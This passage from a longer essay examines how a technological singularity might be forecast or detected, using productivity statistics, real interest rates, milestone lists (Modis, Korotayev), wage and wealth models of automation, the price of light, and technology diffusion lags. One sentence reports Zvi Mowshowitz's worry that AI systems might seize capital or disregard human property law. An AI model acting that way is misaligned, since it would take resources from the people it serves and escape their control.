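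Quality improvements are harder to account for. When a phone gets a better camera at the same price, statisticians should record a price cut and more output, but they often don't. Nordhaus considers an extreme case in which they underestimate productivity growth in consumers' information technology by 10 percentage points a year. Because these products make up about 2.5 percent of output, he concludes that overall productivity growth would be understated by 0.025 percentage points. He seems to have misplaced a decimal point, since 2.5 percent of 10 is 0.25. An error of 0.25 points a year is substantial when productivity is growing by 1 or 2 percent, but tiny next to his threshold of 20 percent.

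The 2026 figures show how much price estimates affect measured investment. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), the upward revision to third-quarter investment came mostly from software, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices. When statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more software.

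Errors like these make the level of output wrong, but they can't easily hide a singularity of Nordhaus's kind. Suppose the economy grew by 20 percent a year while the statistics showed 2 percent. After five years, true output would be about two and a half times its starting level, while measured output would be only 10 percent higher. More than half of output would be missing from the accounts. That seems unlikely if statisticians were still counting houses, cars, meals and electricity reasonably well.

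Reorganisation delays the productivity gains from a new technology. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors, and firms that adopt AI have to retrain staff and redesign their work before they gain much from it. Little of this effort is counted as output, so measured productivity can even fall at first. Slow productivity growth is therefore weak evidence against a singularity ten years from now, though it is much stronger evidence that explosive growth hasn't already begun.

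### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets might avoid the delay, because bond prices change as soon as investors' expectations do. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Attracting savings then requires a higher return, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish formalised this argument for advanced AI. Expecting a catastrophe would also raise the rate, since people who don't expect to survive have little reason to save.

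In a simple textbook version, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate they expect in their consumption. With impatience of 1 percent a year and growth of 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. Now suppose investors think that growth might jump to 30 percent a year in five years' time. The ten-year rate depends on how likely they consider it:

| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
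|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

Interest rates would be unmistakably high if investors were convinced that explosive growth was five years away. But if they gave it only a one-in-ten chance, rates would be less than a percentage point higher than usual, and ordinary events can move rates by that much.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds, and considers the July reading elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. Several things could raise this yield even if nobody expects a singularity. For example, companies borrowing to build data centres compete for savings. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate in September 2026, for the first time in three years, and that inflation for the year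 to that month was 3.6 percent. The rate increase came too late to explain the July reading, but it will make later ones harder to interpret.

The main objection is that investors may not see a singularity coming. A moderate interest rate shows that the people who move bond prices don't expect explosive growth soon, but they may never have considered it carefully. Investors who knew better could in theory push rates up immediately by borrowing heavily at today's low rates to profit from a later rise, but lenders limit how much each investor can borrow, and someone who is right about 2036 could still run out of money in 2030. Professional investors also have little experience of such growth, since no economy has grown by 30 percent a year for long except when recovering from a collapse or exploiting a new oil field.

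High interest rates would therefore be stronger evidence for an approaching singularity than low rates are against one. If the ten-year real rate rose to 8 percent while inflation was low and no central bank was trying to slow the economy, explosive growth would be one of the few remaining explanations. A rate of 2 or 3 percent is compatible with a singularity that investors do not anticipate, or that they expect only after the bonds mature.

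## Cultural measures such as milestones, discoveries and public attention

Cultural measures cover changes in knowledge, institutions and ways of life that economic statistics miss, such as the invention of writing. The historian Henry Adams made an early forecast based on such a measure. He began with the doubling of coal extraction, extended the same law to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

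Most later forecasts use a milestone series, a dated list of events that its compiler considers turning points. If the gaps between the events keep shrinking, the forecaster extends the pattern to the date when the gaps would reach zero.

### Turning dates into complexity

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the best-known list. His first version came from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice of events could be biased. He therefore combined thirteen lists in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), including Carl Sagan's calendar of the universe, one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, one by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and one of his own. He merged their 302 dates into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

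Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added, but there is no agreed way to measure complexity. He reasoned that a milestone matters more if it adds more complexity, and also if more time passes before the next one. So he defined importance as the gain in complexity multiplied by the time to the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, which gives

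ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the gain in complexity, I is the importance, and ΔT is the number of years to the next milestone.

Modis dates the Renaissance to 539 years before 2000, the Industrial Revolution to 223, and the next milestone, a cluster that includes modern physics, electricity and the car, to 100. The Renaissance came 316 years before the Industrial Revolution, so it added I/316. The Industrial Revolution came 123 years before the next milestone, so it added I/123, about 2.6 times as much as the Renaissance.

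The formula uses only the dates of these events. "Complexity" here is just the reciprocal of the gap to the next milestone, and the assumption that the milestones were equally important can't be tested with these data. The formula also makes a milestone's complexity depend on what happens afterwards. Modis's 2002 fit put the next milestone after the internet (1995) in 2033, 38 years later. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) instead counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, which shortens the gap to 28 years and raises the internet's calculated complexity by about a third.

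### Two futures from the same list

Modis fitted two curves to the gains in complexity, plotting them by each milestone's number on the list instead of by calendar year. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the last. On the other curve, total complexity follows a logistic, so the gains rise, peak and fall. Modis put the peak at about 1990, so change would never be as fast again. He also inferred that the universe is roughly halfway through its life.

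The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent, but that doesn't rule out the exponential. The two curves are almost identical for most of the list and separate only at the end, where the gaps are 123, 50 and 45 years. The last gap is barely shorter than the one before, which favours the logistic. Sagan's was the only other list that covered the twentieth century, and Modis distrusted its spacing of recent events, so he added his own list partly to fill that period. He also assigned the error margins for his own list's milestones arbitrarily. The choice between the two curves therefore depends on the period for which he had the least independent evidence.

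Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on computing power, but in *The Singularity Is Near* he also used Modis's milestones as evidence of acceleration. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago it occurred, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil concluded that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes in method, doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would contain as much change as about 15,000 years at the rate of 2000. The rate in Modis's list doubles much more slowly. The gap after the 1777 milestone is 123 years and the gap after the 1950 milestone is 45, so the rate rose 2.7-fold in 173 years, doubling about every 120 years.

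According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replied to Modis that they disagree only about how long S-curves take to level off. Modis has previously expected an S-curve to level off too early. In 2005 he projected that internet use would stabilise at around 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent.

Modis's curve is exponential in milestone number, which makes it hyperbolic in calendar time. After the internet, the gaps between its milestones are 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Even an endless series of such gaps adds up to only about 25 years, so the curve goes to infinity in about 2020 or 2021.

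### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the hyperbola directly. He took the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had used, replaced each gap with a rate (one divided by the gap), and found that the best fit was

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. In 1829, 200 years before the pole, this gives about one milestone a century. In AD 29 it gives about one every thousand years. The curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates.

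He then did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which has 20 entries, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. The fit was just as close, and the pole came out at 2027. Panov had used a different method on his own list and got 2004.

| List | Method | Date | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | Logistic | About 1990 | Fastest change |
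| Modis | Exponential by milestone number | 2020 or 2021 | Pole |
| Modis | Korotayev's hyperbola | 2029 | Pole |
| Panov | Panov's own method | 2004 | Pole |
| Panov | Korotayev's hyperbola | 2027 | Pole |

Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029. He notes that world population stopped following a hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before the pole, and thinks that technological change has begun to slow in the same way. He therefore reads the pole as a sign of an inflexion point, after which the pace of change declines over the long term. This puts him closer to Modis than to Kurzweil, even though his curve, unlike theirs, runs to infinity. He has also moved away from Modis's assumption that one law has held since the Big Bang. Korotayev (2024), *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treats the early development of the universe as a separate, decelerating phase.

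If the hyperbola had continued after 1995, there would have been further milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and another this year. Modis counts only one, AI. This agrees with Korotayev's view that the acceleration has ended, though neither his pole nor Johansen and Sornette's can be used to date the slowdown.

### How memory can produce a hyperbola

Recent events are easier to remember than distant ones, so memorable events can seem to come faster even if history isn't speeding up. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this doubt about a pattern he described in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, where the gaps between notable events over 40,000 years seem to shrink, reaching zero within the next few decades. A follow-up, *2006* (2007), suggests that both people and history books may give equal space to periods that grow exponentially longer going back in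 time. If so, people in any century would see history converging on their own time.

Suppose that historians writing in 2000 remember events from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 years ago, and so on. The gap between each event and the next is half the earlier event's age, so the rate of events is 2/(2000 − t), where t is the earlier event's year. This is Korotayev's formula with almost the same constant and a pole in the year of writing, and it fits the list perfectly whatever the events are.

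Modis's method comes close to this. He sorted his 302 dates into periods that lengthen logarithmically into the past, and chose their lengths so that each would contain one cluster. He says the clusters became obvious when he plotted the dates, but a list with one event per period will look roughly hyperbolic wherever the events fall within their periods. On average, each of his milestones is 2.25 times as old as the one after it.

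The close fit is also less impressive because the gaps in Modis's list range from billions of years to 45 years. Over so wide a range, even a twofold error in one gap has little effect on the fit.

Korotayev's best evidence is that Modis and Panov compiled their lists independently and shared no sources. Modis used works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists publishing in Russian. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists. This shows that neither man copied the other, but two people with the same habits of memory could choose different events and still produce the same curve. If history followed a law with definite turning points, the lists should agree better on what those points were.

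The agreement between 2027 and 2029 is also less striking than it looks, because the date depends on the last few milestones, and these are very similar in the two lists. A milestone from a million years ago fits a pole in 2129 about as well as one in 2029. Both lists have a milestone in 1950, followed by one in 1991 for Panov and 1995 for Modis. On Panov's curve, the 41-year gap after 1950 alone is enough to put the pole in 2027. Moving his last date by ten years would move that result by 19 years.

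Korotayev's comparison also can't show whether the sources within each list copied one another. The problem is worse in Modis's 2025 update, which draws partly on 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT. Modis checked and edited them, but ChatGPT was trained on existing texts, probably including earlier lists of this kind. Several eminent scientists also contributed, but they saw a list first and each suggested only one or two additions.

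In response to the memory objection, Modis argues that people don't forget the most important events, and that his curve depends mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, too short a period for any to have been lost. That is a fair reply about forgetting, but people can also exaggerate the importance of recent events.

Memory can't explain all of the acceleration, because growth in population and output sped up too, and hand axes changed little over hundreds of thousands of years. Lists written in 1700 or 1900 would help separate the effect of memory from real acceleration. If the milestones in those lists also got closer together towards the year of writing, memory would explain much of the pattern. Modis's and Panov's lists can't provide this test, because they were written at around the same time.

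### Checking the milestone forecasts

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) turned both of his original curves into calendar dates. The last column below gives the forecasts from his 2025 update, which covers only human history and has 14 milestones. These forecasts are ranges because he fitted the curve to two versions of the data.

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic, 2025 update |
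|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

The exponential curve also implied a fifth milestone in 2021. Modis saw none of the five and took this as confirmation of the logistic curve. If AI counts as a milestone, the logistic was ten years late, which is still much better than the exponential.

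But Modis also decided which events counted as milestones. In a 2012 book chapter, he recalled someone telling him that he should have included Facebook, and asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) does include social media, in the same milestone as AI and big data. If he had listed it separately and dated it to about 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, it would have fallen within three years of the first milestone date that the exponential predicted.

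The slowdown that Modis predicts has also not appeared in his list of milestones. In the 2026 version, the gaps since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and none is longer than the one before. His prediction of longer gaps comes from the curve he chose. He supports that choice by pointing out that annual additions to world population peaked in 1997 on his fitted curve, about 25 years before the peak in complexity, and that a newborn takes roughly that long to start contributing. He accepts that this isn't proof and calls the milestone method a heuristic.

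Even an accurate date for a future milestone would not identify the event. Modis suggested that the 2078 milestone might be teleportation or the creation of life. Boyer had predicted two future milestones without dating them. People would devastate other species and the environment, and then people would disappear.

### Hawkins's mindsteps and LePoire's physics

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins proposed an even simpler series. His "mindsteps" are fundamental changes in how people think, and Sandberg gives his formula for the year of each:

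M(n) = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ⁿ)

Each gap is a quarter of the one before, so the dates converge on 2053. The formula gives mindsteps in 1543 and 1926, then in about 2021 and about 2046. It has three adjustable numbers (the starting date, the scale and the ratio between gaps), and Hawkins had only five data points, so such a close fit is easy to get. Someone could count ChatGPT, released in 2022, as a near match for the 2021 date, but nothing in the formula would identify a mindstep that went unnoticed.

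David LePoire's history of physics, which puts the midpoint of progress in 1925, uses more data but relies on a stronger assumption. He assigned discoveries to subfields such as optics and quantum mechanics, and plotted the cumulative fraction of each subfield's discoveries over time. The curves were roughly logistic. He then assumed that physics as a whole followed a logistic curve too, and fitted that curve to the subfields' median dates. But calculating these fractions requires a total, and nobody knows how many discoveries an active field has yet to produce. If the total includes only discoveries made so far, every field will seem to be nearing completion.

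### Counting discoveries and measuring research

Counting every discovery avoids choosing a few turning points, but a forecaster still has to decide whether all discoveries are equally valuable. According to Rescher's law, which Sandberg describes, the total number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of total investment in science. Suppose that every tenfold increase in investment brings 100 first-rate findings, and that investment grows by 5 percent a year. A tenfold increase then takes 47 years, so scientists make a steady two or so first-rate findings a year. Second-rate findings may grow in proportion to investment. If so, the count of all findings would grow exponentially even though the count of first-rate findings grows linearly.

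*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, compares rates of improvement, for example in chip density and crop yields, with the amount of research behind them. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity in semiconductors comes from this paper. Fisher and Severini report that Bloom and his colleagues also found that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. To keep growth constant, research effort must therefore double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5 percent a year.

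Fisher and Severini contrast this halving with the doubling they say believers in transformative AI would expect. The contrast is too strong, because an intelligence explosion can happen even while research productivity falls. If AI doubled the effective number of researchers every year, a halving every 13 years would offset little of the gain. However, productivity would probably also fall faster, because more researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner.

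In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to measure how disruptive 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were. A paper's score moves towards 1 when later authors cite it but none of the earlier work it cites, which suggests that it replaced that work. The score moves towards −1 when they cite both, which suggests that it built on that work. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly stable, much as Rescher's law would suggest, while the number of other works grew.

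Critics, including Vincent Holst and colleagues in 2024, attribute most of the decline to gaps in the data. If a paper's references are missing from the database, no later paper can be recorded as citing them, so the paper automatically scores 1 if it has any citations. Such gaps are more common for older papers. Suppose they affect 5 percent of papers at the start and 0.5 percent at the end, while all other papers average 0.02 throughout. The overall average then falls from 0.069 to 0.025, a drop of almost two thirds, even though the science has not changed. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after allowing for this problem. Longer reference lists also lower the scores, because they give later authors more chances to cite something on them. Because the size of the decline is still disputed, the index is a poor basis for forecasting the date of a singularity.

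### Papers and public attention

Simple counts of papers have fewer technical problems, but they mostly measure how many people are working on a subject and how often they publish. Researchers also apply fashionable terms to work they would once have called something else. For example, Cam Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI models, but that number could rise sharply because the word had become popular, even if the models had stopped improving. Paper counts can therefore show when researchers became interested in a technology, but not how far it has advanced.

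Public attention can track progress even less closely. *Accelerating Dynamics of Collective Attention* (2019), by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, found that a popular hashtag stayed among Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. A straight line through those two averages reaches zero in 2022, which would have meant that hashtags left the top 50 as soon as they entered it. The paper attributes the faster turnover to competition for limited attention. As people produce and consume more material, the public loses interest in each topic sooner, whether or not anyone has discovered anything.

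## Personal wealth and living standards

Personal measures, such as income and wealth, are closer to everyday life than counts of papers or hashtags, but a singularity could raise some of them and lower others.

| Measure | What it records | Likely course if machines take over most work |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | Total output divided by population | Rises very fast |
| Median income | What the household in the middle receives | Depends on who owns the machines, and on taxes |
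| Real wages | Pay for an hour's work, after inflation | Rise while machines help workers, then may fall |
| Household net worth | Assets minus debts | Rises for some owners and falls for others |
| Work time | Hours of work needed to buy a fixed good | Falls only if the good's price falls faster than wages |

Output per person is an average, so a few people can raise it on their own. If ten households earn $50,000 each and one of them starts earning $5.05 million, average income rises elevenfold, but the median stays at $50,000.

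### When population growth absorbs the gains

Total output accelerated for thousands of years before most people got any richer. In Kremer's model, better technology leads to a larger population, not higher living standards. Growth rates that Hanson collected in 1998 suggest that this changed only after 1750, when world population was growing by 0.4 percent a year and consumption per person wasn't growing at all. By 1825, consumption per person was growing by 0.8 percent a year, about three fifths of total growth, and its share was about the same in 1995. If the crude consumption figure for 1750 is anywhere near right, a forecaster tracking living standards then would have found no trend to extend, even though the Industrial Revolution was about to begin.

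Hanson defined an economic singularity as growth in consumption per person much faster than 3 percent a year, the rate at which he assumed people discount the future. An economy that doubled every year wouldn't qualify if its population doubled too, which is possible for machines but not for humans.

### Falling wages in a booming economy

On 30 September 1998, Hanson announced a model of such an economy, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on the Extropians' list, two weeks after Vinge restated his position there. The worry behind the model dates back at least to the Industrial Revolution, when, according to the economist Paul Krugman, David Ricardo came to believe that machinery could push wages down while raising total output.

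The fuller version of Hanson's paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), explains how this could happen:

1. At first, a machine that could replace a person costs too much, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, and wages rise in line with output per person.
2. Computer prices keep falling until a machine worker is as cheap as a human one.
3. Investors then build machine workers for as long as the wage they can earn exceeds the cost of owning them. That cost is the interest on the purchase price plus the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper.
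4. This competition ties everyone's wage to the price of a machine: wage = (interest rate + rate of price decline) × price.

Suppose that a machine able to do one person's job costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. The wage is then $40,000 a year. Two years later, the machine costs $50,000 and the wage has fallen to $20,000.

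With numbers Hanson considered conservative, output grows 4.3 percent a year before machines replace workers and 45 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. Over ten years at the faster rate, output rises about 90-fold. The number of workers, nearly all of them machines, rises about 2,900-fold, and the wage falls from $40,000 to $1,250. Population growth again absorbs the gains, but the added population is machines.

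People could still get richer, because they don't have to live on wages. If they kept a constant fraction of all capital, including the machine workers, their average income would rise nearly 80-fold over those ten years.

The fall in wages also depends on machines being able to do every job. Hanson considers a small change in customers' preferences, where they insist on a human for some services, perhaps because a human waiter confers status. If such jobs keep labour's share of output at 5 percent, down from 25, growth slows somewhat, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18. But wages rise instead of falling, doubling about every 28 months once people have moved into those jobs.

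Hanson assumes that investors can build machines instantly and that machines never wear out, so a real transition would probably take longer. In a version of his model where computers take over jobs gradually, wages at first rise with computers' productivity. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that the transition is far away.

### What ownership does to a household

Total wages can fall while output rises even if growth is slower than Hanson's. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60 to 20 percent. Total wages fall from 60 to 40, and the income of capital owners rises fourfold, from 40 to 160. With labour's share at 20 percent, output would have to triple to keep total wages at 60.

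The table shows what happens to households that each start with $50,000 a year if every kind of capital gains equally and the number of workers stays the same.

| Source of income at the start | Income afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wages only | $33,333 |
| 90% wages, 10% capital | $50,000 |
| 60% wages, 40% capital | $100,000 |
| Capital only | $200,000 |

A household that gets a tenth of its income from capital breaks even, and one that gets less loses.

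Many households own too little to be protected in this way. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no shares in 2022. It puts the US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

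The kind of asset matters too. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel argue that an inexpensive house would gain little from automation, since nobody uses it to make computers, robots or energy. It could even lose value, because interest rates rise if investors expect rapid growth, and higher rates make future income worth less today. A house that provides $20,000 worth of housing a year forever is worth about $667,000 at an interest rate of 3 percent and $250,000 at 8 percent. The owner's net worth would fall by more than half, although the house would be just as good to live in.

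Trammell and Patel expect full automation to bring labour's share of income close to zero. If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the income Gini might settle at about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich tend to save more and can invest in private companies closed to small savers. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000. A fortune that grows two percentage points a year faster than another doubles in relative size about every 35 years, so the gap would keep widening.

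Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise but considers a labour share of zero an extreme case. That would require either machines that are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or returns on capital that stay high however much capital accumulates. Rapid progress works against high returns by making last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks capital's share might instead stop at 50, 60 or 70 percent. Even if labour's share of output fell from 60 to 30 percent, total wages would rise as long as output more than doubled.

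In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he doubts that people would still own and control the capital in such a world, since AI systems might acquire it or ignore human property law. If he is right, even the households at the bottom of the table above would have no lasting protection. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises the related concern that a society which no longer needs people's labour has less reason to look after them.

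Taxes can change a household's income without changing the technology. Fortune (2026) describes proposals that include drastic tax cuts for workers, wealth taxes, and a fund for people who lose out. In the example where output doubles, a 12.5 percent tax on capital income would raise 20, enough to return workers to their original income of 60. Albrecht would object that the tax discourages investment, which lowers wages as long as production needs workers. Trammell and Patel favour taxing capital heavily but warn that owners could move it abroad.

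Recent US figures don't show a collapse in wages. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* puts the rise in real wages since the 1990s at more than 40 percent. Cato opposes taxes on AI and has an interest in a cheerful picture, but even its figure amounts to little more than 1 percent a year. Census Bureau estimates put median household income at about $83,700 in 2024, roughly the same as in 2019 after inflation, while output per person rose by about 9 percent. The pandemic makes those years unusual, but they show that average output can grow for years while the middle household's income stays flat, even without machines replacing most workers.

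### The price of light

Real wages also depend on a price index, and price indexes handle new goods badly. Suppose that an hour of light costs $1 from candles and 10 cents from a new kind of lamp. Light becomes 90 percent cheaper when people switch to the lamp, but a statistician who tracks candle prices until everyone has a lamp, and lamp prices after that, may record no change because neither price moved.

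Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the size of this error for lighting. He chose lighting because it provides the same service in every century. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* reports that he burned wood and sesame oil himself and measured the light with a meter. The table, based on the BBC's account of his results, shows how long 60 hours of work could keep the equivalent of one modern bulb lit.

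| Light source | Light from 60 hours of work |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | About 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | More than 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent, early 1990s | 52 years |

Nordhaus found that conventional indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 over almost two centuries from about 1800, or by nearly 4 percentage points a year.

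The effect on living standards is much smaller, because people spend little on light. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that lighting has taken a steady 0.72 percent of world output for 300 years. At that share, correcting Nordhaus's error raises estimated real incomes today by only about 5 percent. Equitable Growth's figures, a 162,000-fold fall in price and a 0.72 percent share, imply that people are about 9 percent richer than they would be with Babylonian lighting, though it reports 90 percent.

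Light is also an unusual product. *The Price of Nails since 1700* reports that the price of nails fell by a factor of about 15 relative to other consumer goods, even though nails have barely changed. Real wages are a reasonable guide to living standards if most goods resemble nails, but they could miss large gains if many goods resemble light or didn't exist in 1800. Even then, real wages would still show an acceleration if the error in their growth rate were the same every year.

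Measuring living standards in work time avoids the need for a price index. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents Nordhaus's results this way, starting in 100,000 BCE. But the series has no clear trend that could be used to date a singularity. In the BBC's figures, the light that an hour's work could buy doubled about every five years between 1900 and 1920, then about every 15 years until 1990. It then rose more than fivefold in a couple of years when a new kind of bulb arrived.

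Measured living standards depend just as much on which good we compare wages with. In Hanson's model, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices, so the hours of work needed to buy a computer stay constant, but the hours needed to buy food double every two years if food prices don't change.

### Nordmann and his grandmother

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, used his own family to argue that technological progress has slowed. His grandmother lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the arrival of computers and the contraceptive pill, but in his view the moon landings had led to little, and biotechnology and nanotechnology hadn't affected his life at all.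 He concluded that he had seen less progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents.

Nordmann's comparison has an advantage over Kurzweil's curve because he considers what inventions did for people. But it depends on which inventions come to mind. One reader who began with the same impression listed the changes since about 1957, from pacemakers and container shipping to email, and abandoned it as the list grew. Nordmann also wrote in 2008, before most people had smartphones.

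Another difficulty, illustrated by Nordmann's figure for child mortality, is that medicine could keep improving at the same proportional rate while each generation noticed less of it. A fall from 150 deaths per thousand children to 30 saves 120 lives per thousand, but a further fall of 80 percent saves only 24. Nordmann may be right that his grandmother's life changed more than his own, but this doesn't show that the underlying technology advanced more slowly in his lifetime. His argument works better against people who claim that ordinary life is already changing faster than ever. It has little bearing on a threshold singularity, which needn't affect households before it happens.

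### Separating progress from its distribution

A forecaster can split median income into two parts:

median income = output per person × (median income ÷ output per person)

Median income can be written as output per person multiplied by the ratio of median income to output per person. Output per person measures economic progress, and the ratio measures how much of it reaches the middle household. Their growth rates add, so if output per person grows by 2 percent a year and the ratio falls by 1 percent, median income grows by about 1 percent. While the ratio is stable, median income is a good measure of progress, and it reflects ordinary life better than total output does. When machines start replacing workers, the ratio could change rapidly, and median income would then depend mostly on ownership and taxes.

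Wages would still be a useful guide for policy. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) proposes taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise, because a fixed tax does serious harm if it rests on a wrong guess about whether AI will replace workers or help them. This rule responds to AI's current effect on workers, so it doesn't require a forecast of when a singularity will come. Wages couldn't provide that forecast, since in Hanson's model they rise on the way to explosive growth and fall once it begins.

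If the forecast event is a change in ordinary life, such as typical income doubling within five years, median income is the right measure by definition. But median income can double without technological progress. In a country where the median is half the average, a government could double the median once, without any growth, by sharing all income equally.

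## How long a new technology takes to reach ordinary users

Even a household with a rising income can't buy a technology that its makers keep in the laboratory. The time between a technology's first existence and a stated level of availability or use is its diffusion lag. It can be a few months or more than a century, depending on which level a writer has in mind. Four dates cover most of what people mean when they say that a technology has arrived:

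- existence, when it first works for anyone;
- access, when people outside the organisation that made it can get it;
- ordinary price, when a typical buyer can afford it;
- majority use, when at least half of the people or firms that could use it do.

No single date shows how extensively people use a technology. A home counts as electrified whether it has one electric lamp or is full of electric appliances.

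The table gives the four dates for electric light in American homes and for AI at the level of o3, an OpenAI model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

| Date | Electric light in US homes | AI at o3's level |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 1879 | December 2024 or earlier |
| Access | 1882 | April 2025 |
| Ordinary price | Between 1900 and 1920 | August 2025 |
| Majority use | About 1920 | Not yet, worldwide |

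Thomas Edison demonstrated his electric lamp in 1879 and opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, and that it took roughly another two decades to reach half of them. According to the BBC's figures, the price of light, measured in hours of work, fell at least fifteenfold between 1900 and 1920.

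OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table of models. In August 2025 it added GPT-5, which scores slightly higher than o3 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, to the free version of ChatGPT, with usage limits. AI at this level took about eight months to reach a price ordinary people could afford, while electric light took at least 20 years. But people could use o3 on phones and computers they already owned, whereas electric light needed new wires in streets and houses.

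### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long 15 technologies, including railways, telephones, cars and the internet, took to reach 166 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention. The 2008 draft, which explains the method in detail, gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

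They didn't know when each country first used each technology, so they inferred the year from later growth. Use of a technology, adjusted for a country's income, tends to rise steeply at first and then flatten, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For example, the tonnage of steam and motor ships implies adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method failed for about a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, usually because it put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

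Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this line of work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, close to the 42 years that *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) found for 25 technologies.

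| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

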